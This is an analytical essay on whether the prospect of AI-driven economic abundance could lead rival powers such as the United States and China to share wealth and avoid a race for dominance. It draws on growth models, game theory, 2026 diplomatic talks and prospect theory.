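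Leaders may also gain more from victory than their countries do. Suppose A's ruler personally gets 1% of the country's holdings under a deal, but 5% after a victory that captures 90% of the total. Victory would then give the ruler nine times as much wealth as the deal, but the country only 1.8 times as much. If failure means losing the growth and leaves the ruler with 1% of the initial 0.5, the ruler breaks even at a 0.76 chance of victory, compared with 0.92 for the country. A ruler who expected to be overthrown after a failed bid would be more careful.

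Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, call this kind of gap political bias. They measure it by comparing the risks and rewards of war for the decision-maker with those for the country as a whole. Without bias, and if both sides can enforce a treaty, one country can always offer the other a payment that avoids war. If the bias is strong enough, no payment can prevent war. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may decide whether to gamble on advanced AI, and that these people's public lives suggest they have unusually little fear of existential risk. Experiments and historical cases are a better guide to how leaders take risks than any assumed value of θ.

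Voters also may not judge a deal by how much richer it makes them. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager 2016) finds that leaders are sometimes most popular when they divide a disputed good equally, because people use fairness as a rule of thumb. It also finds that hostile language from a foreign leader makes compromise look imposed from outside, which gives leaders at home more reason to choose war. A leader who accepted 30% of the larger total would make the country 600 times richer, but might still lose office for accepting less than half.

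## Growth models and engineering estimates of how much abundance, and when

Drexler's bargain depends on very large growth within the period decision-makers plan for. A thousandfold rise would take about 201 years at 3.5% a year, but about 26 years at 30%, which is less than a working life. Over a 20-year planning horizon, the total would double at 3.5% and grow 190-fold at 30%.

A smaller expansion would still provide much of the same deterrent. Assuming logarithmic utility, and that an attacker who fails loses all the growth, an attempt to seize a 90% share needs a 0.80 chance of success to break even if the expansion is tenfold, compared with 0.92 if it is a thousandfold. Tenfold growth takes 67 years at 3.5% a year and about nine at 30%. Drexler's argument can therefore hold even if growth falls well short of a thousandfold, but growth at the usual pace does little to support it.

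### Growth models and weak links

Economists who model AI usually treat it as a new supply of labour and ask how well that labour can stand in for everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the economy as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Total output Y depends on the amount Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the supply of one task is unlimited. A restaurant with a thousand robot cooks and one human waiter can serve only as many meals as the waiter can carry. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links.

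Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed. Output would then rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, unlimited software would add less than 1% to GDP. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP, and automating all of it would add less than a fifth at the same σ. The result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.75, automating cognitive work would more than triple output, and at 1 the gain would be infinite. At 0.3, machines would have to take over all but one ten-millionth of costs to raise output a thousandfold.

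This formula assumes that displaced workers stay idle, so it understates the gain. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that these workers could move to the tasks machines still can't do. If people had to keep doing one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain in the same case.

Jones and Tonetti's full simulation does let firms reassign workers. It also automates research, so automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. The results depend on how fast machines improve compared with people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American business have gained on people by at least 3.6% a year since 1950. If that continues, economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the computer industry, machines have gained on people by 9.5% a year. If the whole economy behaved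 like that, growth would approach 10% by 2040 and income would become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. The equations don't describe a real economy once income is infinite, but a thousandfold gain would come before that point. Jones (2026) raises the 2040 growth figure to 13% in updated slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

The historical estimate behind the slower path is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If firms automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum rate at which machines gain on people falls from 3.6% a year to 0.1%. The distant future is also hard to infer from history. On the slower path, an economy in which 3% of tasks can never be automated looks the same for 75 years as one in which machines eventually do everything.

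Physical tasks may be among those that resist automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that some things people do easily, such as handling objects, are hard for machines. Its model assumes that at least one essential physical task is infinitely expensive to automate, in which case people keep working even with unlimited computing power.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which discoveries in one field speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Davidson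 and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

Much of the disagreement is about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its author expects automation earlier than Jones does. A growth model can show how much this timing matters, but the timing depends on AI systems and robots that nobody has built yet.

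### Machines that build machines

Another approach, from engineering, is to estimate how quickly a fully automated economy could copy itself. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the American government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, such as the electricity, ore and machining that aluminium smelters need. In his model, he replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, kept the production methods of 2017, and found that output could double about once a year.

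The present economy cannot do this because new factories need new workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could build its own workers and reinvest far more. If it reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months. Growth would still start slowly because there are few robots today and few machine tools to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. If the first doubling took four years and the next nine took 20 months each, a thousandfold expansion would take 19 years.

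In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier gain that needs no robots. AI could watch manual workers through phone cameras, advise them as they work, and reorganise their firms. They estimate that this would double each worker's output and triple each firm's, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold, which would be enough to change the incentives considerably. But the estimate assumes that ordinary firms can match the best ones, whose advantage may come partly from better machines or locations. It may also count the effect of good workers twice, since good firms tend to employ them.

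For the next stage, in which robots build robots, Davidson and Hadshar also estimate a doubling time of about a year. One of their methods compares what American manufacturers produce in a year with the value of their equipment, and the other asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They call the piece a rough research note. The biological comparison is its weakest part, because robots, unlike animals, need manufactured computer chips to multiply.

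Binder gives a firmer basis for doubling times of weeks in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* by working out the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels cannot double in less than about a week.

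Solar farms today take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, largely because manufacturers build panels to survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel needs to last only long enough to help make its replacements. Binder therefore designed one to last a year. It is a thin plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. The system, including iron-air batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, would generate the energy used to build it in 10.4 days. Binder gets a minimum doubling time of 16 days after adding construction delays and the energy needed to build the factories. His other designs range from nine to 23 days.

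These figures are limits on how fast energy supply could grow, and other industries may grow more slowly. Robots and chips have long supply chains that are harder to analyse from basic physics. The panels also rely on perovskites, light-absorbing materials that manufacturers do not yet use in this form at scale. In Binder's version of the 2017 economy with factories running at emergency rates, free energy would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half.

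Binder's numbers also imply a limit on total expansion. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and his panels would supply about 6,000 if they covered all the land on Earth. A thousandfold expansion would take 18,000 terawatts at today's output per unit of energy. Even with all land covered, people would have to produce three times as much with each unit of energy, or collect more energy at sea or in space. A tenfold or hundredfold expansion would leave land for other uses.

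Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that many people have estimated how capable AI will become, but few have worked out how hard it would be to build particular technologies with its help. Epoch could name only one public example that made explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's work on energy. It would like others to choose a technology, specify the number and ability of the AI workers, and estimate how long they would need. As evidence that such exercises can succeed, Epoch cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. It admits that it chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. Even a sound calculation like Tsiolkovsky's shows only that something can be built, not when it will be.

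Rapid growth is also a problem for Drexler's argument, because it turns the same head start into a larger gap in output. At 3.5% a year, a country two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival produces 7% more. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, the leader produces four times as much. The growth that makes sharing attractive within a normal planning horizon could also give the leader enough factories that it no longer needs its rival's agreement.

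### What the economy shows in late 2026

None of this acceleration is clearly visible yet. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). At the faster rate, a thousandfold rise in output would take 164 years.

Much of the increase came from building AI rather than from using it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports from the government's first estimate that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% rate, while investment in housing fell at a 3.3% rate as data centres crowded out home building. Binder expects an industrial explosion to begin in much this way, with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and builders. But any large investment boom would have the same effects, even one that ended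 in disappointment.

Output per hour is a better test of whether AI is making work more productive. It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau revised this to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1%. These figures make it hard to argue that abundance has already begun, but they do not show which forecasters are right, because Jones and Binder both expect total output to respond slowly while people still do most physical work.

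Automation is further along in software than in machinery. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Annual production of humanoids was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. Production of robotic arms, which factories rely on, was doubling about every eight years.

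Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The world's output of some precision gearboxes would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. By comparison, billions of people do physical work. The estimate leaves out robots that help build other robots, which would matter more later.

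AI that can plan a cyberattack may therefore arrive years before AI that can build everyone a house. Jones warns that weak links can slow the benefits of AI and speed up the harm, since an attacker needs to break only one link. Rivals would then have to keep the peace for longer before the wealth arrives.

### Goods that stay scarce

Some things would remain scarce even if Binder's fastest estimates were right and the population stayed the same. Robots could build more houses but not more seafront on the same bay. People would still have only 24 hours a day, so politicians and musicians would compete for the same amount of attention. Only one country could be the most powerful. Binder adds that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and that human services such as babysitting would become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Jones expects people to keep valuing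 art, music and sport that involve other people.

How much this matters depends on how much people care about goods that do not grow. Suppose a power gives these goods the same weight as goods that grow a thousandfold, with logarithmic utility for both. Sharing the growth equally is then worth only as much to it as a 32-fold rise in everything. Seizing 90% of both kinds would still add as much utility as before, so the break-even chance of success falls from 0.92 to 0.85. Abundance would still favour caution, but less strongly.

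## Game theory on agreement between rivals before abundance arrives

Until the wealth exists, rivals can only promise each other shares of it. They would have to agree while they still compete, and keep the agreement through years in which AI may change which of them is stronger.

### Drexler's payoff table

In his May 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler describes two great powers, A and B, that can each cooperate, by seeking defensive stability, or seek dominance. He counts ordinary deterrence as seeking dominance because, under deep uncertainty, a state that wants enough strength to be safe behaves much like one that wants to be the strongest. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

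| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks dominance | 100, −100 | ±100, ±100 |

In Drexler's payoffs, dominance is worth only five points more than a share of abundance. When both powers seek dominance, each might gain or lose 100, a figure Drexler follows with a question mark. He gives no odds, but if each power is equally likely to win, each gains zero on average.

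With that value filled in, the table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking dominance and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks dominance, A gets an average of 0 by doing the same and −100 by cooperating. B faces the same choice, so both seek dominance and average 0, although each would get 95 if both cooperated.

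If A's chance of winning is p, a race is worth 200p − 100 to it. This exceeds 95 only when p is above 0.975, and few governments could honestly claim to be that sure. But neither side can get the 95 by stopping alone. A power that stops while the other keeps racing trades an even chance of gaining or losing 100 for a certain loss of 100.

Drexler explains the race differently. He writes that informed, rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other, and that they race because they think defensive stability is technically impossible. Correcting that belief would make the payoff of 95 available, but it would not give states confidence in each other. With his payoffs, a state that understood the whole table but doubted its rival would still race.

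### What verification changes

Suppose a power can agree to cooperate and then secretly bid for dominance, and its rival has probability q of discovering the bid in time to respond. If the rival does, the two race, which is worth 0 on average. A secret bid against a cooperating rival is therefore worth 100(1 − q). That falls to 95 when q is 0.05, so even inspectors who missed 19 bids in 20 would remove the gain from cheating a cooperating rival.

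A also has to consider that B may be cheating. If A cooperates and B makes a secret bid, A loses 100 when it fails to notice and gets 0 when it notices in time. Let b be A's confidence that B will cooperate. Cooperation is A's better choice when

b > (1 − q)/0.95.

When q is 0.05, A would have to be certain that B will comply. When q is 0.5, A needs to be only 53% sure, and when q is 0.9, only 11% sure. Inspections help A by making cheating less profitable and by giving A time to react if B cheats anyway.

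Once q passes 0.05, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by racing if the other races. Mutual cooperation can then last without either side acting against its interests, but the race can also last if both sides expect it.

These low thresholds depend on the five-point gap and on an evenly matched race. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the gap may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred territory. If cooperation were worth 50 instead of 95, inspectors would have to catch half of all secret bids to deter cheating. A strong favourite also needs stronger assurances. A power with a 90% chance of winning an open race values that race at 80, so it loses little if its rival catches it cheating. Detection deters it only when q reaches 0.25, and even at 0.5 it would have to be 95%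 sure that its rival would cooperate before it did so itself. Judging whether inspectors could achieve such rates requires knowledge of engineering and the history of arms control.

### Whether winning is worth having

Another assumption in the table is that the winner gets the full 100. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions this in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (April 2026). She argues that many people building AI very fast does not make it a race unless going fast is also their best selfish move. She compares the AI competitors to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the word "race" to justify risking other people's lives and to explain why they have given up on coordinating with rivals.

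A philosophy teacher makes a similar case with formulas in a 2026 online post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Let a pause by both sides be worth 0, winning W, and losing control of the AI −D. Building alone is then worse than pausing once the chance of losing control exceeds

W/(W + D).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, or assurance game. How bad it would be to lose to the other side affects how much trust a state needs, but not the threshold.

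Drexler's table suggests why abundance might matter. If winning is worth 100 and losing control is worth -100, the threshold is 50% when restraint is worth nothing, but 2.5% when cooperation is worth 95. A leader who would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe to escape a stalemate has much less reason to accept it when the alternative is nearly as good as victory. But this reasoning holds only if cooperation also lowers the risk of losing control. Two powers that shared the proceeds but built the same dangerous system together would face the same risk, and each would still prefer to dominate.

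Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from assumptions that advocates of racing themselves make. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this, then rivals have reason to attack the project before it finishes. An AI that could overwhelm every army would also be a threat to the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Even a controlled system would give a few people the means to seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, yet another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race 1, while a state that builds superintelligence alone gets 2 and its rival 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two figures, which would make restraint best in every case and contradict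 their text.)

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will do the same, even without inspections. This result is much more hopeful than the one from Drexler's table because solitary victory scores 2 out of 10 here. A government that trusted its engineers would give solitary victory a higher score, and so would a ruler who did not mind gaining power at home.

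Katzke and Futerman also describe how fear can keep states racing even when they see the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build. It would stop if inspections brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

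### Promises that power can outgrow

All these games assume that both sides choose only once. In practice, the two powers would agree now and share later, and their strength would change in between. Political scientists have studied this kind of problem as a cause of war.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, begins by asking why states fight at all, since war is destructive and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose that two evenly matched powers dispute a total of 1, and that a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so any split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fail to settle. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit credibly to keeping the settlement.

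Private information is a serious problem with AI, because a state that proved its strength by showing a rival its best unreleased model might also show the rival how to catch up. The commitment problem is more serious, and abundance can make it worse.

Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, when total wealth is 1, and both expect it to reach 1,000 once AI has transformed the economy. War at any time destroys a fifth of everything and leaves the loser with nothing. By the time the wealth arrives, A will have a 95% chance of winning a war. B could then expect only 40 from fighting (5% of 800), so A would not need to give it more. If B attacks now, with an even chance of winning, it can expect 400. Both sides would prefer 500 each to a war now, but nobody can make A keep a promise to split the wealth evenly once it arrives. A cannot pay in advance either, because B would need 360 to make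 up the difference and total wealth today is only 1.

Without growth, A could give B enough today to make waiting as good as attacking. If the total were 1 in each period, B could expect 0.8 over the two periods from attacking now, and 0.04 in the second period from waiting. A could make up the difference by giving B 76% of today's total. The compensation B needs rises with future wealth, but A can't give more than today's total.

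Risk aversion reduces the danger but does not remove it. If the loser of a war kept 1% of what remained and both powers had logarithmic utility, B would value an attack now as highly as a guaranteed 80, but would still expect only about 10 from waiting. As in the arithmetic of shares, the result changes if an early war would destroy the growth. B could then expect only 0.4 from fighting, so it would do better to wait even for an unfair 40.

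*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war. A declining state may attack a rising one, as B does in the example. A state may strike first because doing so gives it an advantage. Or two states may fight over something that will affect their strength in the next dispute, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced computer chips are a modern equivalent, since selling them to a rival strengthens it in later negotiations. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

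A valuable future also makes bargaining harder. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon observed that states which care about the future have more reason to keep an agreement, because breaking it would lose them a long stream of benefits. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for a long time. If the future is worth 1,000 times what the two powers own today, one percentage point of it is worth ten times their current combined wealth. Each could refuse a 49% share for years, leaving both without the protection of an agreement in the meantime.

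### The remedy comes last

Drexler's solution is defence that both sides can verify, which would make a rival's growing strength less frightening. In a closing footnote to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he gives the order in which he expects AI to deliver what this requires:

1. provably secure software
2. structured transparency, which depends on trustworthy software
3. enormous productive capacity
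4. rapid design and deployment of new systems at scale
5. overwhelming deployment of verifiably defensive systems

He is fairly confident about the order because most steps depend on earlier ones. He argues that faster progress could shorten the timetable without changing that order.

In this ordering, much of the danger comes before the remedy. Cyberattacks need little more than software, and a power that has reached the fourth step can deploy new weapons at scale as easily as new defences. The productive capacity that makes people rich arrives at the third step, so abundance could begin while each side is still vulnerable to the other.

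The order helps Drexler's case in one way. Structured transparency comes second, before mass production, and in his payoff table even a modest chance of catching a cheat makes cooperation stable. If inspectors could monitor large AI projects and weapons factories early on, rivals might hold back for years before either had a reliable shield. But inspection reveals a shift in power without preventing it. In the earlier example, B has a reason to attack because it knows that A is about to overtake it.

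### Durable uncertainty

Drexler first answers that nobody will know who is about to overtake whom. Experts disagree about what present systems can do, and automated research will make sudden advances more likely. States also know little about each other's secrets, or about how well they have kept their own. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Even a state that led in technology could not be sure how its weapons would perform against an AI-equipped enemy. He concludes that no power can be justifiably confident of winning, and that this uncertainty will last.

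He thinks confidence is itself dangerous, because a side that believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was losing for good might do something desperate. For instance, it could explode a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected electronics for hundreds of kilometres inland, including those in data centres, without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that its rival would respond only in kind.

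This seems to conflict with Fearon's account, in which uncertainty about strength causes wars. The two are compatible if both powers are uncertain in the same way. When each thinks its chances are about even, cautious leaders on both sides should prefer a settlement. Fearon's danger arises when each side is privately optimistic, for example when both believe they have a 70% chance of winning. On Drexler's payoffs, neither side would prefer an open race to a settlement worth 95 unless its confidence exceeded 97.5%, though milder optimism would still raise the amount of trust it needed to settle.

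Powell provides some historical support for Drexler's fear of clarity. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted. It went to war once it was more certain, because he wanted more than it was willing to concede.

Drexler's answer is weak because it requires uncertainty to last until the defences are ready. A lead in AI may be unclear for years and then become obvious in a few months, particularly if AI research speeds up sharply. Leaders may also be more certain than they should be, a possibility to check against the evidence on how they take risks.

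### The late pivot

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes that governments keep competing for now but prepare to "pivot" to defensive security "late in the game, but before a crisis". He thinks asking them to stop now would be unrealistic. He wants analysts to prepare contingency plans for the pivot, and unofficial talks between the rival countries would spread the ideas behind those plans. He thinks military forces could make this change in years instead of decades, and perhaps in months.

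The arms race would supply much of what the pivot needs. Defence companies, intelligence agencies and military laboratories would keep their budgets and use their factories and expertise to make and check defensive systems. Few of these organisations would lose from the change, which would remove a common source of opposition to disarmament.

The same flexibility creates a problem, since a factory that can switch from attack drones to interceptors within months can also switch back. The pivot also has to happen after the defences become possible and before any power becomes confident enough of victory to refuse. Preparation can help leaders act quickly in that period, but nobody knows how long it will last, and it might never come if one power took a clear lead before the fourth or fifth step in Drexler's sequence.

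### Coercive cooperation

Drexler proposes "coercive cooperation" for situations in which one power sees the case for mutual defence while the other remains set on winning. He says pressure on the reluctant power might overcome three obstacles: ignorance of what is feasible, institutional inertia, and fear that the other side will exploit any restraint.

Much of the pressure to agree would come from the risks of the arms race. Drexler uses the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. Someone making a threat promises to do something that would hurt him too, and that he might not want to do when the time comes, while someone giving a warning only describes what would happen anyway. "If you attack our homeland, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning, and people believe it because nobody doubts the motive. A power could likewise warn that an uncontrolled race might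 destroy both countries, and publish detailed technical studies of the alternative so that its rival's experts could check them.

This could work well against ignorance and inertia, because some officials on the other side may already want the same policy. Drexler also welcomes pressure from the second power on the first. But such pressure does little to reduce the fear of exploitation. A government that fully understands mutual defence may still refuse it because it expects to be weaker in five years and doubts that the promises will last. Drexler says that rejecting mutual security while understanding that it is feasible would signal possible hostile intent, and that the first power would naturally build up its forces in response. That build-up would confirm the fears of a government that had refused because it was afraid of being exploited.

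### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to get through the dangerous years without abundance or trust. States that see a rival approaching dominance could sabotage its AI projects, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. Because every state would expect this response, none would try to become dominant. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

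In terms of Drexler's table, sabotage lowers the value of a bid for dominance the same way detection does. It also gives the weaker side a milder option than war. But Katzke and Futerman count attacks on data centres among the dangers of a race, and Drexler's example of the electromagnetic pulse shows how badly such an attack might go. Sabotage keeps the peace only if everyone agrees which projects would provoke it and the attacks succeed without starting a larger conflict.

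It may also fit poorly with Drexler's sequence, which starts with provably secure software. Such software would make data centres harder to sabotage through cyberattacks. States might then lose their mildest way of stopping a rival well before they had verifiable defences, leaving physical attack as the main alternative.

### Making shares credible early

Another approach is to give rivals a stake in the future wealth before anyone becomes dominant. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that the companies developing advanced AI sell shares to investors worldwide. Foreign citizens and governments could then profit from another country's success, which they might otherwise want to stop. A rival state that owned a fifth of a company would bear a fifth of the loss if it bombed the company's data centres.

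Shares already have courts, markets and accountants behind them, which makes them more credible than a new promise. But the government where the company is based can tax, freeze or seize them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Governments usually hesitate to take foreign property because they want foreigners to keep investing, but a country with a thousand times its present wealth might no longer care about foreign investment.

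Promises to share can also be easier to make while nobody knows who will have to do the sharing. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) suggests that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. States could likewise sign a benefit-sharing treaty to insure themselves against coming second. Deep-sea mining is a discouraging precedent. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention would have required mining companies to share technology with poorer countries. The United States refused to join, and in 1994, before commercial mining had begun, other states dropped the requirement.

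A promised share is safest when the recipient can defend it. In the earlier example, B attacks because its chance of winning a later war will fall to 5%. If A let B keep pace, B could expect 400 from fighting later as well as now, and A would have to honour something close to an even split. A would gain too, since it can expect only 400 if B attacks now but 500 from a bargain between equals. A could help B keep pace by selling it chips, building data centres on B's territory or slowing its own development. Each of these would require A to give up a lead, and B would need some way to check that A had no hidden project. Rivals can therefore promise to share wealth more credibly if they also share power, and the same agreement would probably have to cover both.

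### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China, which would have to make such a bargain, talked about AI several times in 2026. During Donald Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The Americans kept export controls on chips out of that discussion. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two sides had agreed to set up the warning channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

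The dialogue covers ways of testing advanced models but includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again in November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel could prevent a war over an accident, but it does not help either side detect a secret bid for dominance, because each government would report its own incidents.

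At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Earlier that week, the American government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries.

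In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had argued in July for a modest dialogue in which technical experts would exchange good practice on shared risks such as cybersecurity, without negotiating a treaty or discussing export controls. That may be the best way to keep the two sides talking, and Drexler also favours small early steps. But it leaves out chips, which most affect how strong each country will be when they negotiate again. None of the announcements covers dividing the wealth that AI might produce. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods.

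## Experiments and historical cases on how leaders take risks

A few people in Washington, Beijing and the AI companies would decide whether to share the wealth from AI. Drexler's argument in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* is about what "hypothetical well-informed decision makers" should conclude, and his arithmetic assumes they would prefer a large assured share to a gamble for everything. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people make such choices, and some of their subjects have been officials or heads of state.

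### The same share as a gain or a loss

Drexler's model measures how rich a power ends up. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, instead holds that people judge a result as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what they already have. *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, 2013) summarises the theory's main findings. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and they tend to play safe when they expect gains and take risks when they face losses. Most people would take a certain $500 over an even chance of $1,000, but many would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 to avoid a certain loss of $500.

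In a 1992 version of prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people value a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. People also give likely events less weight than they should, so they treat an 80% chance of a gain as if it were about 61%.

Suppose, as before, that A has 0.5 today and can either agree to take 500 or bid for 900, keeping only its 0.5 if the bid fails. Compared with today, the agreement is a gain of 499.5 and victory a gain of 899.5. A will gamble only if its chance of winning counts for more than

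(499.5/899.5)^0.88 = 0.60,

which requires an actual chance of about 79%.

Suppose A has been ahead for years and its leaders already think of the 900 as theirs. The agreement then looks like a loss of 400, a failed bid like a loss of 899.5, and victory like no loss. A will gamble if its leaders give the chance of failure a weight below (400/899.5)^0.88, or 0.49. That happens once its chance of winning exceeds about 44%, so A would accept even odds. The table gives the break-even chances for both cases, and for a power that has come to see an equal share as normal.

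| A compares each result with | Total would have been 1.5 | Total would have been 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.5 it has today | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| An equal share it has come to expect | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| The 90% it expected to win | 0.13 | 0.44 |

Abundance makes A more cautious in all three cases, as Drexler would expect, but none of the figures reaches the 0.92 that logarithmic utility gives. The choice of reference point can also matter more than the abundance. A power that regrets a lost lead in the very rich world is more willing to gamble than a power that has accepted equality in the slightly richer world. The middle row gives some reason to hope that an agreement would last once both sides were used to it, because each would then fear losing its share.

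American companies own far more computing power than Chinese ones, so American leaders could see an equal split as the loss of their lead, while Chinese leaders could see it as a rise in rank. In that case, the Americans would have the better chance of winning and would also need less persuading to gamble. Diplomats could try to present the agreement as an improvement on the present, but domestic opponents could call it a surrender.

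### Experiments on experienced decision-makers

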